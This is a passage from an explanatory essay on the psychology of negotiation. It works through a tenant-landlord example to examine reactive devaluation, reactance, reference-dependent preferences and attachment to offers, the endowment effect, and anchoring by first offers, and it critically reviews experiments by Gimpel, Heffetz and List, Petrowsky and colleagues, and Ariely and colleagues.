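If the landlord makes an offer without a freeze, the tenant should also revise the chance of rising rents to 0.35/0.40, or 87.5%, which makes the missing freeze worth 9. Even a tenant who makes no mistakes will therefore value a term less when the landlord offers it and more when the landlord withholds it, which is the Stanford pattern.

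The direction depends on what the tenant believes about the landlord:

| The tenant's belief | Chance of an offer if worth 10 | Chance of an offer if worth 2 | Worth if offered | Worth if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord's interests are opposed | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4 | 9 |
| The landlord wants what suits the tenant | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8 | 3 |
| The landlord decides by lot | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 |

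People value an offer more when it comes from someone who shares their interests, as when a friend who knows the area recommends a flat. This might be why the Jewish doves did not react to a dovish government's plan as the hawks did.

Reasoning like this can still go wrong because, as Bazerman and Chugh note, negotiators tend to assume a "fixed pie", in which one side can gain only at the other's expense. A tenant who believes this will use the first row of the table when the second or third is correct, and will discount a freeze that the landlord offered just to keep a reliable tenant. This error is serious, but it concerns the landlord's motives, so evidence about them could correct it.

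Even a cash settlement offer can change how a claimant judges their case, although £20,000 is worth the same whoever pays it. In 1994, the legal scholars Russell Korobkin and Chris Guthrie ran experiments in which people considered settlement offers in lawsuits. As Li and colleagues recount, they examined reactive devaluation as one of three psychological obstacles to settling. Suppose a claimant thinks they have a 60% chance of winning £30,000 in court, which makes going to trial worth £18,000 before costs. The insurer offers £20,000. The claimant takes this as a sign that the insurer is worried and raises the estimate to 75%. Going to trial now looks worth £22,500, so the claimant refuses an offer that exceeded their earlier valuation of a trial. To an observer this would look like reactive devaluation, but the claimant values £20,000 just as before and has only raised their reservation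 value.

### Wanting what someone withholds

Reactance, the urge to push back against a restricted choice, involves a change in what people want. Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people find an option more attractive when they are losing it, provided they had believed they were free to choose it.

In one of his experiments, people rated some records, expecting either to choose one to keep or to be given one by the experimenter. When they came back, the experimenter said that one record had not arrived with the shipment. The people who had expected a choice now liked the missing record more, compared with those who had not. They probably didn't infer that the record was better, since a gap in a shipment is almost no evidence of the music's quality. A general liking for scarce things doesn't explain the difference either, because the record was missing for both groups.

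Reactance could explain why students at Stanford came to like whichever plan the university seemed to be passing over. They had campaigned for a say in the decision, and the trustees were about to make it without them. Reactance is a less obvious explanation for the disarmament survey, since the people stopped on the street had not expected to choose between disarmament plans. The theory also suggests that offering a choice could avoid the effect. If the landlord lets the tenant pick either a rent freeze or a new kitchen, the tenant chooses which one to give up. But a tenant who draws inferences from what the landlord offers might still wonder why the landlord offered those two.

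### Disliking whoever made the offer

Dislike is the simplest explanation, but it is hard to test. Agreeing with an enemy is uncomfortable, and people can escape the discomfort by finding fault with the enemy's proposal. In *Intergroup Sentiments, Political Identity, and Their Influence on Responses*, Kahn, Liberman and colleagues measured Jewish-Israeli students' hatred and anger, compassion, and guilt. These sentiments were generally associated with how the students responded to a generic peace plan and to narrower proposals for cooperation. But a student who hates the other side may also oppose a generous plan whoever writes it, and may expect the other side to break its promises. To show that dislike causes the discount, a researcher would have to change only the dislike.

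*Affirming the Self to Promote Agreement with Another* (2011), by Andrew Ward, Ross and others, reported that self-affirmation reduced this discounting. Self-affirmation usually means having people reflect on something they value about themselves, which makes them less defensive. Since this gives them no information about the offer, the finding is hard to explain if discounting is purely a matter of inference. An inferential account could still be right, because a less defensive person may also be less suspicious, and so start with a different estimate of how likely the offer is to be bad.

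### Leaving people nothing to infer

In the disarmament survey, the first Stanford study and the authorship experiments that followed, the researchers decided which author to name or which plan to call imminent. Participants didn't know this and believed that a government or a university had chosen the plan for its own reasons, so they could reasonably draw conclusions from the choice. Random assignment shows that the author's name caused the drop, but it can't separate a change in preferences from a change in beliefs.

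The third study by Maoz and colleagues examined how people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on who they think wrote it, and what role this plays in the devaluation. Suppose a lease allows the landlord to visit "after reasonable notice". If the landlord is a friend, the tenant takes this to mean a few days' notice. If the landlord has a bad reputation, the tenant takes it to mean almost no notice. A tenant who rates the second lease lower for this reason is responding to what he thinks the clause means, so changing it to "72 hours" should remove the difference in ratings. If precise wording removed all of the devaluation, little would be left for dislike or reactance to explain.

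The list of symptoms that Li and colleagues compiled for construction disputes also fails to separate bias from justified suspicion. They define reactive devaluation as a habit of marking down the counterpart's proposals, in extreme cases regardless of quality, and treat it as irrational. Yet most of the 25 symptoms are beliefs that could be correct, such as that the counterpart's compromise is only a tactic or that there is still room to bargain. Another symptom is marking down a proposal after learning that it rests on information one doesn't have, which is sensible when buying a used car, for example. A questionnaire built from this list would measure suspicion, and some people with high scores would have good reason to be suspicious.

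A stricter test uses outcomes whose value everyone knows. Sally Blount's *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995) did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Blount asked people for the smallest share of $10 they would accept. The average was nearly $3 when they believed the proposal came from another player who would keep the rest, but little more than $1 when they believed a random device had set the split.

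Nobody in this game could suspect a hidden flaw in a two-dollar share, so doubts about its worth can't explain why people rejected it. The source of an offer can evidently matter by itself. Many people were probably refusing to reward greed, so the rejections don't show that they liked the money less. An economist could also keep the assumption of a fixed utility function by counting "someone took advantage of me" as part of the outcome. The result comes from lopsided splits, so it is a poor guide to how a tenant would respond to an ordinary offer from a landlord who behaves decently.

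Combining this with the Stanford design would give a clearer answer. The experimenter would tell tenants everything about two flats, then draw lots in front of them to decide which one the landlord must offer. Tenants who only make inferences should give both flats the same ratings as before, as in the last row of the table. If ratings of the offered flat still fell relative to those from people who saw no offer, the cause would have to be reactance or dislike. Having a friendly landlord make the offer in half the cases would help distinguish the two.

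## How past offers become reference points

Gimpel argued that a tenant who hears a landlord offer a flat with a lift starts to feel entitled to the lift. A later offer without one then looks like a loss, even if it includes a balcony that the tenant would have preferred at the start. He was predicting the opposite of what should happen if people discount whatever the other side offers, in which case the offer of a lift would make the tenant keener on the balcony.

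### Why giving up a mug is harder than not getting one

The argument builds on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to explain how people choose between gambles. The theory includes reference dependence, the idea that people judge an outcome by comparing it with a level they have in mind, called a reference point. For example, a tenant who expected a rent of 1,000 would be pleased with 900, while one who expected 800 would be disappointed. The theory also includes loss aversion, the idea that people give a loss more weight than an equal gain. In 1991 Tversky and Kahneman extended both ideas to risk-free choices between options with several features, such as flats.

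Loss aversion can make it harder to trade concessions. Livneh points out in *Overcoming the Loss Aversion Obstacle in Negotiation* that negotiators give more weight to what they give up than to what they get in return. Suppose the tenant already counts on a balcony worth 12 points, and the landlord offers to replace it with a rent cut worth 15. The swap would leave the tenant 3 points better off, but a tenant who counts losses double values it at −24 + 15 = −9 and refuses.

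The best-known evidence is the endowment effect, economist Richard Thaler's term for people valuing a thing more once they own it. In 1989 Jack Knetsch gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them swap. Since the items were assigned by chance, about half the people should have preferred the other item and wanted to trade. *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?* (Heffetz and List, 2011) reports that people were at least eight times more likely to keep what they had. *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility* (Smith, 2018) reports that in experiments with prices, owners commonly ask two to three times what others will pay for the same thing. Loss aversion would explain both results, because an owner counts giving up the mug as a loss, while a buyer counts getting it only as a gain.

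A tenant who is still negotiating owns nothing yet, but Gimpel (2007), in *Preferences in Negotiations*, proposes that offers affect negotiators much as ownership does, by changing what they expect to end up with. He calls this the attachment effect and compares it to auction fever. Someone who has held the highest bid for a long time may feel that the item is almost theirs, and bid past their own limit to get it back when someone outbids them.

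### When the lift comes off the table

Let $x_i$ be the points a package contributes on issue $i$, and $r_i$ the points at the tenant's reference point on that issue. A simple value function adds up the gains and losses issue by issue:

$$v(x\mid r)=\sum_i g(x_i-r_i),\qquad g(d)=\begin{cases}d & \text{if } d\ge 0\\ \lambda d & \text{if } d<0\end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$ measures loss aversion. At $\lambda=1$ gains and losses count equally, and at $\lambda=2$ losses count double.

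Before any offers, the tenant compares each flat with one that has neither a lift nor a balcony, so at equal rent the lift flat scores 10 and the balcony flat 12.

Now the landlord offers the lift flat, and the tenant takes it as the new reference point. The lift flat scores 0 because it provides exactly what the tenant now expects. The balcony flat brings a gain of 12 but loses a lift worth 10. Losses count double, so it scores 12 − 20 = −8. The tenant now prefers the lift flat, despite learning nothing new about either flat.

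The reference point need not move all the way. Gimpel allows for partial adjustment, citing work by Michal Strahilevitz and George Loewenstein, who found that people get used to owning things gradually. A simple rule moves the reference point a share $a$ of the way towards the last offer, $o$:

$$r_i^{\text{new}}=r_i+a\,(o_i-r_i)$$

After the lift flat has been offered once, the reference point for the lift is $10a$. The lift flat then scores $10-10a$ and the balcony flat scores $12-20a$. The balcony flat scores higher until $a$ reaches 0.2, where both score 8, and the lift flat scores higher above that.

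That threshold is low because the tenant was nearly indifferent at first. If the balcony were worth 18 points, $a$ would have to exceed 0.8. The reversal also depends on loss aversion. With $\lambda=1$, the balcony stays 2 points ahead wherever the reference point moves, and even a tenant who has fully adjusted to having the lift will switch only if $\lambda$ is above 1.2. But repetition can make up for slow adjustment. With $a=0.1$, three offers of the lift flat move the reference point from 0 to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71 points, and the tenant switches after the third offer because the reference point has passed 2.

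The landlord's next offer can switch the order back. The table shows a tenant with $a=0.5$ whose landlord offers the lift flat first and then the balcony flat.

| Landlord's latest offer | Reference point, lift | Reference point, balcony | Score of lift flat | Score of balcony flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Lift flat | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Balcony flat | 2.5 | 6 | −4.5 | 1 |

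The offer also lowers the lift flat's score from 10 to 5, even as it puts that flat ahead of the balcony flat. A tenant who rated the lift flat by itself might therefore rate it lower after the landlord offered it, which would look like reactive devaluation, yet still choose it over the balcony flat. This could explain the drop among the loan officers, but not why the students showed none.

All this depends on people keeping a separate reference point for each issue. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, Gimpel (2005) stresses that he does not mean a target for the whole package. If the lift offer only gave the tenant a total of 60 to beat, the balcony flat at 62 would still beat it, and no change of target could reverse the order. Some evidence for separate reference points comes from outside bargaining. In 1993 Bruce Hardie and colleagues fitted a model of this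 kind to shoppers' recorded purchases, and it predicted their brand choices better than a standard model did.

Gimpel's own example describes a stronger effect than the formula does. A negotiator turns down an offer worth more than her own last request because it is slightly worse on one issue than an offer she has already received. In invented numbers, a landlord first offers a tenant 20 points on repairs and 20 on the length of the lease. The tenant asks for 30 on each, and the landlord replies with 15 and 55. The new offer is worth 70 points, 10 more than the tenant asked for, but a tenant who treats the first offer as a minimum on every issue rejects it because it is 5 points lower on repairs. A tenant who measures gains and losses from the first offer, and only counts losses double, would value the new offer at 35 − 10 = 25 points and their own request at 20, and so would prefer the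 new offer.

### The scripted landlord

In April 2005 Gimpel tested the idea on business students at the University of Karlsruhe, who logged in from home to negotiate a hypothetical tenancy. The rent, the lift and the balcony were negotiable, and the instructions fixed everything else about the flat. The landlord was a computer program that made offers from a prepared list, in order, while the student made counteroffers. If neither side had accepted after six offers each, an arbitrator imposed a deal.

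Each student faced one of four kinds of offer sequence. In two of them, the lift was fixed, so that either every offer included one or none did, while the rent and the balcony varied at random with a slight drift in the student's favour. In the other two, the balcony was fixed in the same way and the lift varied.

A second landlord then brought all the students to the same contract, which included a lift and a balcony. Gimpel asked each student what rent would make up for losing the lift, and what rent would make up for losing the balcony. If offers don't affect preferences, the average rent cut should be about the same in all four groups.

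| Landlord's offers | Students | Rent cut for losing the lift | Rent cut for losing the balcony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift in every offer | 13 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Lift in no offer | 14 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Balcony in every offer | 7 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Balcony in no offer | 8 | 15.2 | 3.9 |

Students who had seen a lift in every offer asked for an average of 12.9 to give it up, while those who had never seen one asked for 4.9. For the balcony, the averages were 31.3 and 3.9. Both differences were significant at the 5% level. Reactance would predict the opposite, with students asking for more when the landlord had withheld the lift or balcony.

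The groups were very small. Of the 47 students who logged in, four gave up partway and Gimpel dropped another for using the browser's back and forward buttons, which left 42, or seven per group. A single student who asked for 100 would add 14 to a group's average. Gimpel's test used the ranking of the answers, so one extreme figure is unlikely to have produced the significant result, but it could easily have distorted the averages.

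The attribute that the landlord did not manipulate is a useful check. Students who were always or never offered a balcony were offered the lift at random, so the two groups should have put similar prices on the lift. They asked for 28.5 and 15.2. That gap of 13.3 is larger than the gap of 8 that was taken as evidence of attachment to the lift. The larger gap was not statistically significant, but it also faced a stricter test, because Gimpel used two-sided tests where he predicted no difference and one-sided tests where he predicted one.

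The students who always saw a balcony may simply have named high figures for everything. Subtracting the gap for the lift, which was not manipulated, reduces the balcony gap from 27.4 to 14.1. In the other pair of groups, the gap for the unmanipulated attribute had the opposite sign, so the same subtraction raises the gap from 8 to 11.4. Both corrected gaps still have the sign Gimpel predicted, which is probably the best argument for his interpretation.

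The comparison of all four groups supports the prediction less well. Students who saw the lift in some offers should have become less attached to it than those who saw it in every offer, but both groups who saw it only sometimes asked for more to give it up (28.5 and 15.2, against 12.9). The averages for the balcony are in the expected order: 31.3 for always, 10.7 and 14.1 for sometimes, and 3.9 for never.

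The balcony gap is also too large for the value function above to explain. If losses count double, losing the lift takes 10 points from a tenant who has not adopted it as a reference point at all, and 20 from one who has adopted it completely. The requested rent cut could therefore double at most. For the lift it rose by a factor of 2.6, which is possible if the students were somewhat more averse to losses than the function assumes. For the balcony it rose by a factor of eight, and a few unusual students in those two groups seem a more likely explanation than losses counting eightfold.

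The students also had little reason to think hard about their answers. One participant won €50 in a lottery, regardless of their answers. Gimpel notes that students could enter the lottery fastest by accepting the landlord's first offer, but nobody did, and only one accepted the second. This suggests that they took the bargaining seriously, though it doesn't show that they took as much care over the questions about rent at the end.

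A student could also ask for more without having become attached to anything. If every offer includes a lift, they may conclude that flats at this rent normally have one, and that a flat without a lift should be cheaper. Or they may feel that the landlord has already conceded the lift, which gives them a claim to it. Gimpel's book opens with a case of this kind from the Camp David talks of 1978. According to Jimmy Carter, Anwar Sadat's advisers warned him against signing an agreement with the United States alone, because Israel could later treat Egypt's concessions as the starting point for new talks. They were worried about how Israel would argue, which has nothing to do with what Egypt wanted. They were also reasoning deliberately, whereas Gimpel's attachment effect is supposed to be unconscious.

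The results do count against the stricter version, in which people refuse to accept less on any issue than an earlier offer gave them. Students who had seen a lift in every offer still named a rent at which they would do without one, and on average that rent was not far below the original.

### A second experiment, with real rewards

Gimpel's book adds a laboratory experiment meant to answer some of these objections. This time participants' rewards depended on what they did, so a careless choice could reduce their reward. They again bargained over several issues with software that followed a prepared strategy, and Gimpel analysed which of two products they chose afterwards. Unlike answers to the rent questions, this choice doesn't depend on how well people can put a price on a single feature.

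This experiment also favoured the attachment model over one with fixed preferences. Gimpel used the data to estimate how far individual offers moved the reference point, and so measured $a$ instead of assuming it. Because the rewards were real, student indifference is a less likely explanation for the result. But both experiments used software opponents, which kept the offers comparable between groups but left out much of what happens between people. A human landlord might explain why the lift is no longer available, and that might make the tenant mind either less or more.

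### Several reference points at once

Older evidence that people use offers as reference points comes from negotiations about price alone. Henrik Kristensen and Tommy Gärling asked people to imagine buying a flat, gave them a reservation price and the seller's first offer, and varied both figures to see how the counteroffers changed. According to Gimpel, the buyers most often used the seller's offer as their reference point, but the market price also mattered in some versions, and no single figure dominated.

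Kristensen and Gärling assumed that a buyer adopts one reference point at a time, so they had trouble explaining why several figures seemed to matter. They suggested that buyers might switch between figures, or that the results averaged over buyers who were using different ones. Gimpel proposed that a reference point can be a mixture of figures. If a flat's market price is 200,000 and the seller asks for 240,000, a buyer who moves halfway towards the offer will have a reference point of 220,000 and will see a price of 210,000 as a gain of 10,000, while a buyer who kept to the market price would see it as a loss.

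The averaging explanation is hard to rule out. If half the buyers used 200,000 as their reference point and the other half used 240,000, the average would be 220,000, just as it would if every buyer mixed the two. Asking the same buyer to judge several prices would help to distinguish these cases. A buyer with a mixed reference point should start to see prices as losses at around 220,000, whereas a buyer who uses only one of the figures should do so at 200,000 or 240,000.

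In later work, the same two researchers found that people adjusted their reference points as they negotiated. Neither set of experiments can show a reversal like the tenant's, because only the price was at stake and a buyer always prefers to pay less. In such negotiations, a new reference point can only change how good or bad a given price feels and perhaps whether the buyer accepts it.

Strahilevitz and Loewenstein found that the endowment effect grew the longer people had owned something, and that some of it remained after they had given it up. If offers work in a similar way, a lift that has been on offer for a week should be harder to give up than one the landlord first mentioned an hour ago, and the tenant should keep wanting it for a while after the landlord withdraws it. The rule with the share $a$ has both properties if the landlord keeps making offers. With $a=0.5$ and one offer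 of a lift, the reference point is 5 points. If the landlord then offers a flat with neither a lift nor a balcony, the reference point falls to 2.5, and the tenant still slightly prefers the lift. After a second such offer it falls to 1.25, and the tenant prefers the balcony again.

However, the rule counts offers, while Strahilevitz and Loewenstein varied how long people had owned an object. The rule would treat a single offer the same whether the tenant replied in a minute or after a week of imagining where the furniture would go. A landlord's offer also gives the tenant much less than ownership.

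### What the mug experiments measure

Attachment to offers extends the endowment effect to things people don't own, and some economists doubt that the endowment effect itself comes from loss aversion. Charles Plott, who proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that people name higher prices when selling than when buying because they misunderstand the experiment. In the usual procedure, people name a price and any trade happens at a randomly drawn price, so their best strategy is to name their true value. People who are used to haggling may not see this, and may ask for more than they would accept. When Plott and Zeiler trained people in the procedure with worked examples and paid practice rounds, the gap between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared.

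Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden later repeated the procedure. They also found no gap for mugs, but they did find a clear one for lottery tickets, even though the same people had received the same training. Misunderstanding therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless the training works for mugs but not for lottery tickets.

In a second paper in 2007, Plott and Zeiler examined experiments like Knetsch's, in which people swap one object for another. Someone who is handed a mug by an experimenter may take it as a hint that the mug is the better item, or feel that it would be rude to give it back. Heffetz and List describe the resulting disagreement among economists. Some treat the effect as evidence of loss aversion, and when it doesn't appear, they say the reference point was not properly established. Others attribute the effect to uncertainty about the objects and the situation,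 which is consistent with ordinary fixed preferences. Prospect theory is very hard to refute unless someone specifies where the reference point comes from.

In Gimpel's experiment, confusion about the question or a habit of asking for too much should have raised the figures in all four groups. That would have made the answers noisier without creating a difference between students who had seen a lift in their offers and those who had not. Hints are a more serious worry, because the groups saw different offers. A landlord who includes a lift in every offer might seem to be suggesting that lifts matter, much as an experimenter who hands out mugs might seem to be recommending them.

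Researchers also disagree about whether loss aversion is as common as textbooks suggest. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that the evidence for it is weaker than most researchers assume. If people weighted losses only slightly more than gains, offers could still reverse a preference between two nearly equal flats, but only if the reference point moved almost all the way. With $\lambda=1.25$, the tenant would switch only if $a$ were above 0.8.

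### Expecting something without owning it

To make the theory testable, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that a person's reference point is what they recently expected to get. Someone who thought they would probably take home a mug should feel a loss if they don't get it, and so should pay more to get it. *Price Expectations and Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Rutledge, Alladi and Cheung, 2022) explains that Kőszegi and Rabin called this an attachment effect, the same term Gimpel uses. Their effect depends on how likely people thought they were to own something, while Gimpel's depends on the offers people receive. But Gimpel assumes that offers have their effect by changing expectations, so experiments on expectations test a step in his argument.

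Heffetz and List removed ownership. They sat 102 people at tables with a mug and a pen, and assigned each person one of the two by coin toss. Some people had a 99% chance of having to take the assigned item and a 1% chance of getting the one they chose. For the others, the odds were reversed. Everyone took a quiz to check their understanding, then chose an item.

If expectations set the reference point, the item assigned by the coin should have affected choices most among people who were almost certain to get it. In that group, people assigned the mug were 8 percentage points more likely to choose it than people assigned the pen. The gap was 17 points among people who were almost certain to get a free choice, which is the opposite of the predicted pattern. A second experiment with 434 people also found no good evidence that expectations mattered.

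Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster got a more favourable result with people who already owned a mug. A coin toss gave each person either a 10% or a 90% chance of being allowed to trade it for a pen. Of those with a 10% chance, 77% chose to keep the mug, compared with 44% of those with a 90% chance. When a second group couldn't see how the chances were assigned, the pattern reversed, with 38% keeping the mug at a 10% chance and 71% at a 90% chance. Heffetz and List mention a possible reason: people who don't know where the odds come from may read them as information about the mug. The tenant is in a similar position, since landlords don't choose their offers at random.

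In another experiment, Ericson and Fuster asked people what price they would sell their mug for. Those who were more likely to keep their mug asked for $0.38 more, a difference that could easily be chance. Rutledge and colleagues report that a large replication by Colin Camerer and colleagues found a difference of $0.95 (p = 0.005), but they describe the overall evidence on expectations as highly mixed.

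Smith came closest to the case of an offer that falls through. He gave people a 10% or a 70% chance of winning a water bottle, had them draw a marble to see whether they had won, and then asked them to value the bottle. Losers who had faced the 70% chance had probably expected to win, like a tenant who was counting on a lift. They were willing to pay $4.22 on average, compared with $4.12 for losers who had faced the 10% chance. Winners who had faced the 70% chance wanted $7.30 to part with the bottle.

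With typical values for loss aversion, Kőszegi and Rabin's model predicts that the disappointed group would have paid roughly $6.40, about 55% more than the other losers. Smith argues that the experiment was sensitive enough to detect this difference because it clearly detected the effect of owning the bottle. But the two groups of losers had only 15 and 14 people, and their answers varied widely. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −$2.70 to +$2.90, which includes the predicted difference of $2.25, so we can't tell from this result whether people forget a lost hope at once.

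On balance, these experiments suggest that expectation alone is a weak or unreliable source of attachment. An offer might create a stronger attachment than a stated probability does, because the tenant can picture a particular flat and may spend days planning to live in it. Gimpel's experiments varied the offers directly, so their results don't depend on whether Kőszegi and Rabin are right. But the experiments don't show whether the students had come to expect a lift or to see one as normal, or had formed some other attachment.

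Averages may also hide people who react in opposite ways. Rutledge and colleagues measured each participant's loss aversion and found that 6% gave losses less weight than gains. They cite another study in which 23% did. A tenant who counts losses at half weight would prefer the balcony even more after being offered a lift. With the lift as the reference point, the lift flat would score 0 and the balcony flat 12 − 5 = 7, so the balcony's lead would grow from 2 points to 7.

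## How first offers and gain or loss wording affect valuations

A landlord who opens at a rent of 1,200 will usually get more than one who opens at 1,000. One reason may be anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just considered, even an irrelevant one. In a 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel numbered 0 to 100, asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the result, and then asked for their own estimate. People who had seen a higher number gave higher estimates, although they had watched it come from a spin of the wheel.

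A landlord chooses an opening offer deliberately, so the tenant can learn something from it. The tenant may respond with a higher counteroffer because the flat now seems worth more to them, because they think similar flats cost more than they had assumed, or because they doubt that this landlord will accept less than 1,100. Only the first is a change in valuation, and most experiments on first offers can't separate it from the others.

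### Two explanations of anchoring

According to the insufficient adjustment account, people start at the anchor and move away from it only until they reach a plausible figure. If the tenant finds any rent between 900 and 1,050 plausible, they will stop at 1,050 when the anchor is 1,200 and at 900 when it is 700.

According to the selective accessibility account, the tenant considers whether the flat could be worth 1,200 by thinking of reasons why it might be, such as the new kitchen or the view, and still has these reasons in mind when settling on a figure. This comes closer to a change in valuation because the tenant ends up thinking differently about the flat, whereas an adjustment that stops early affects only the number.

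Neither account has done well in recent tests. If people adjust step by step, those with less time should stay closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025) found no such effect in four studies with 898 people. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, who wrote it, would discard the current version of the model, though they still consider adjustment the most promising idea. Adam Harris and colleagues (2019) failed to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory. Psychologists therefore know much more about when anchoring occurs than about why.

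### First offers in 90 studies

*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of first offers, combining 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. It reports each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. It also applies several corrections for publication bias, which arises because journals are more likely to publish statistically significant results.

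| Comparison | Number of effects | Average *g* | Corrected estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the deal: moving first or second | 80 | 0.42 | −0.13 to 0.32 |
| Value of the deal: correlation with the size of the first offer | 53 | 1.56 | 0.82 to 1.44 |
| Value of the deal: ambitious or moderate first offer | 187 | 1.14 | 0.32 to 0.56 |
| Reaching a deal after an ambitious first offer | 13 | −0.42 | no bias found |
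| Recipient's satisfaction after an ambitious first offer | 41 | −0.40 | −0.34 |

Opening ambitiously has a better-established advantage than moving first, which may have none. The average size of that advantage means little, though, because it depends on how far apart the experimenters set the high and low opening offers. Petrowsky and colleagues estimate that each extra 1% between the two offers adds about 0.045 standard deviations to the effect, so a seller who opens 10% higher gains about 0.45. The correlation between opening offers and outcomes (equivalent to *r* = 0.62) is the hardest result to interpret, because a seller with another buyer waiting can open high and refuse to come down, and would get a good price even if the opening offer had no effect.

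The findings on the drawbacks of ambitious first offers showed little sign of publication bias. But the result on failed negotiations comes from only seven studies, all of single-issue negotiations.

First offers affected the value of the deal less when people negotiated more than one issue. The effect averaged 1.17 for one issue, 0.35 for two, and 0.71 for three or more. The figure for two issues comes from five studies, so it probably doesn't mean that adding a third issue makes first offers more powerful. With three or more issues, the advantage of moving first was 0.21, which is not reliably different from zero. One reason may be that an opening package reveals what the person proposing it wants. If the landlord proposes an early moving date and the tenant secretly wants one too, the tenant can pretend to be doing the landlord a favour and ask for a lower rent in return.

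### Bidding for a plant and a café

Petrowsky and colleagues also ran two preregistered experiments in which Americans played buyers against a scripted seller. In the first, 1,052 people bargained over a pharmaceutical plant, for which they could pay at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. In the second, 1,069 people bargained over several issues in the sale of a café and needed a deal worth at least 6,300 points to them. After hearing the opening offer, buyers estimated how likely the talks were to fail and rated their relationship with the seller. They then made up to four counteroffers, and the seller rejected any that fell short of the opening demand.

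Higher opening offers from the seller led to higher counteroffers, more pessimistic predictions and worse ratings of the relationship. Each step up in the opening offer raised the final counteroffer by 0.50 standard deviations for the plant and 0.38 for the café. The script probably accounts for some of this, since a buyer asked for $21 million could accept that price and had no reason to bid more. First counteroffers avoid most of this problem, and the effect on them was smaller, at 0.32 and 0.22 standard deviations per step. The effects on counteroffers were reliably weaker for the café, but the number of issues may not be the reason, because the two scenarios also differed in other ways.

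After their last counteroffer, buyers rated statements about eight possible mechanisms. As expected, sellers who opened higher seemed more powerful, and buyers who saw them that way offered more. The results did not support either anchoring account. Buyers who thought more about the plant's good points did offer more, but a higher opening made them think about those points less. The abstract's statement that selective accessibility drove the effect on counteroffers is therefore misleading, because this mechanism would have lowered counteroffers. Buyers who faced higher openings were also less likely to feel that they had stayed too close to the seller's figure. Petrowsky and colleagues suggest that an outrageous demand makes people too angry to think about the plant's good points, and that someone who answers $36 million with $24 million feels they have moved far from the seller's figure.

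Anger was the best predictor of pessimism about reaching a deal, and of poor ratings of the relationship in both experiments. But people answered these questions at the end, so the anger they reported may partly reflect the seller's repeated refusals.

### What a higher counteroffer means

These buyers were told to pay no more than $25 million, and that limit was the same whether they heard $21 million or $36 million. Their counteroffers therefore can't show that the plant became more valuable to them.

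The tenant's counteroffer can rise while the tenant's valuation stays the same. Suppose the tenant would pay up to 1,050 and assumes that landlords will accept about 90% of their first demand. The tenant offers 900 if the landlord opens at 1,000, and 990 if the landlord opens at 1,100. The higher demand raises the offer by 90 because it changes the tenant's guess about the landlord's limit, while the tenant's own limit is still 1,050.

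The measures that researchers use differ in what they can reveal:

| Measure | What an anchor could have changed |
|---|---|
| Counteroffer | The person's valuation, their idea of a fair price, their guess at the other side's limit, or their tactics |
| Agreed price | The same, and also which negotiations end in a deal |
| Reservation value, stated in confidence | The person's valuation, or their idea of what the alternatives cost |
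| Later willingness to pay, with no opponent | The person's valuation, or their idea of the market price |

Average agreed prices can mislead because they exclude negotiations that fail. Suppose four buyers would have paid 20, 22, 24 and 26 million, an average of 23 million. If an insulting first offer drives away the two who would have paid least, the average rises to 25 million, even though the other two pay no more than they would have anyway.

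A reservation value that someone states confidentially is better evidence of valuation, but it can also rise because the person's beliefs change, for example if they come to think that rents have gone up everywhere. The best test of valuation would use an anchor that contains no information, a product that people have already tried, and no opponent to outguess.

### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

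Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, ran nearly this test. They played people an unpleasant high-pitched noise for 30 seconds, then asked some whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. People then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. As in the mug experiments, a randomly drawn price decided whether they heard it and what they earned.

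People who had first considered 50 cents asked for an average of 60 cents to hear the noise, compared with 40 cents among those who had considered 10. The gap persisted over nine rounds, even though people could hear the noise repeatedly. Yet their prices rose sensibly with the length of the noise, averaging 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 for 30 and 66 for 60. Judging by these averages alone, people would seem to know exactly what the noise was worth to them.

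The pattern also appeared with ordinary products. Fifty-five business students said whether they would buy various items at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball.

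Ariely and colleagues think that people have only a rough range of acceptable prices until they have to give an answer. An anchor can influence that first answer, and people then keep later answers consistent with it. In another experiment, people heard three different noises and considered payments of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, or the reverse. The first amount seemed to affect the price they asked for the third noise more than the latest amount did. People who started at 10 cents and had just considered 90 asked for 45 cents, while those who started at 90 and had just considered 10 asked for 63.

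If this is right, an anchor can change how much rent a tenant would pay for each feature of a flat without changing which feature the tenant values more. For example, a tenant might value a lift at 30 a month and a balcony at 36 after hearing a low number, or at 60 and 72 after hearing a high one. The balcony is worth a fifth more than the lift in both cases, but the tenant would pay an extra 50 a month for a flat with a balcony only after hearing the high number.

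It isn't clear that people in these experiments came to dislike the noise more. In one experiment, the anchor had no reliable effect on how people ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus. In another, people chose between the noise and having a finger squeezed in a vise. The noise was chosen by 72% of those given the low anchor and 64% of those given the high one. The high anchor may have made the noise seem worse, but with only 44 people the difference could easily be chance.

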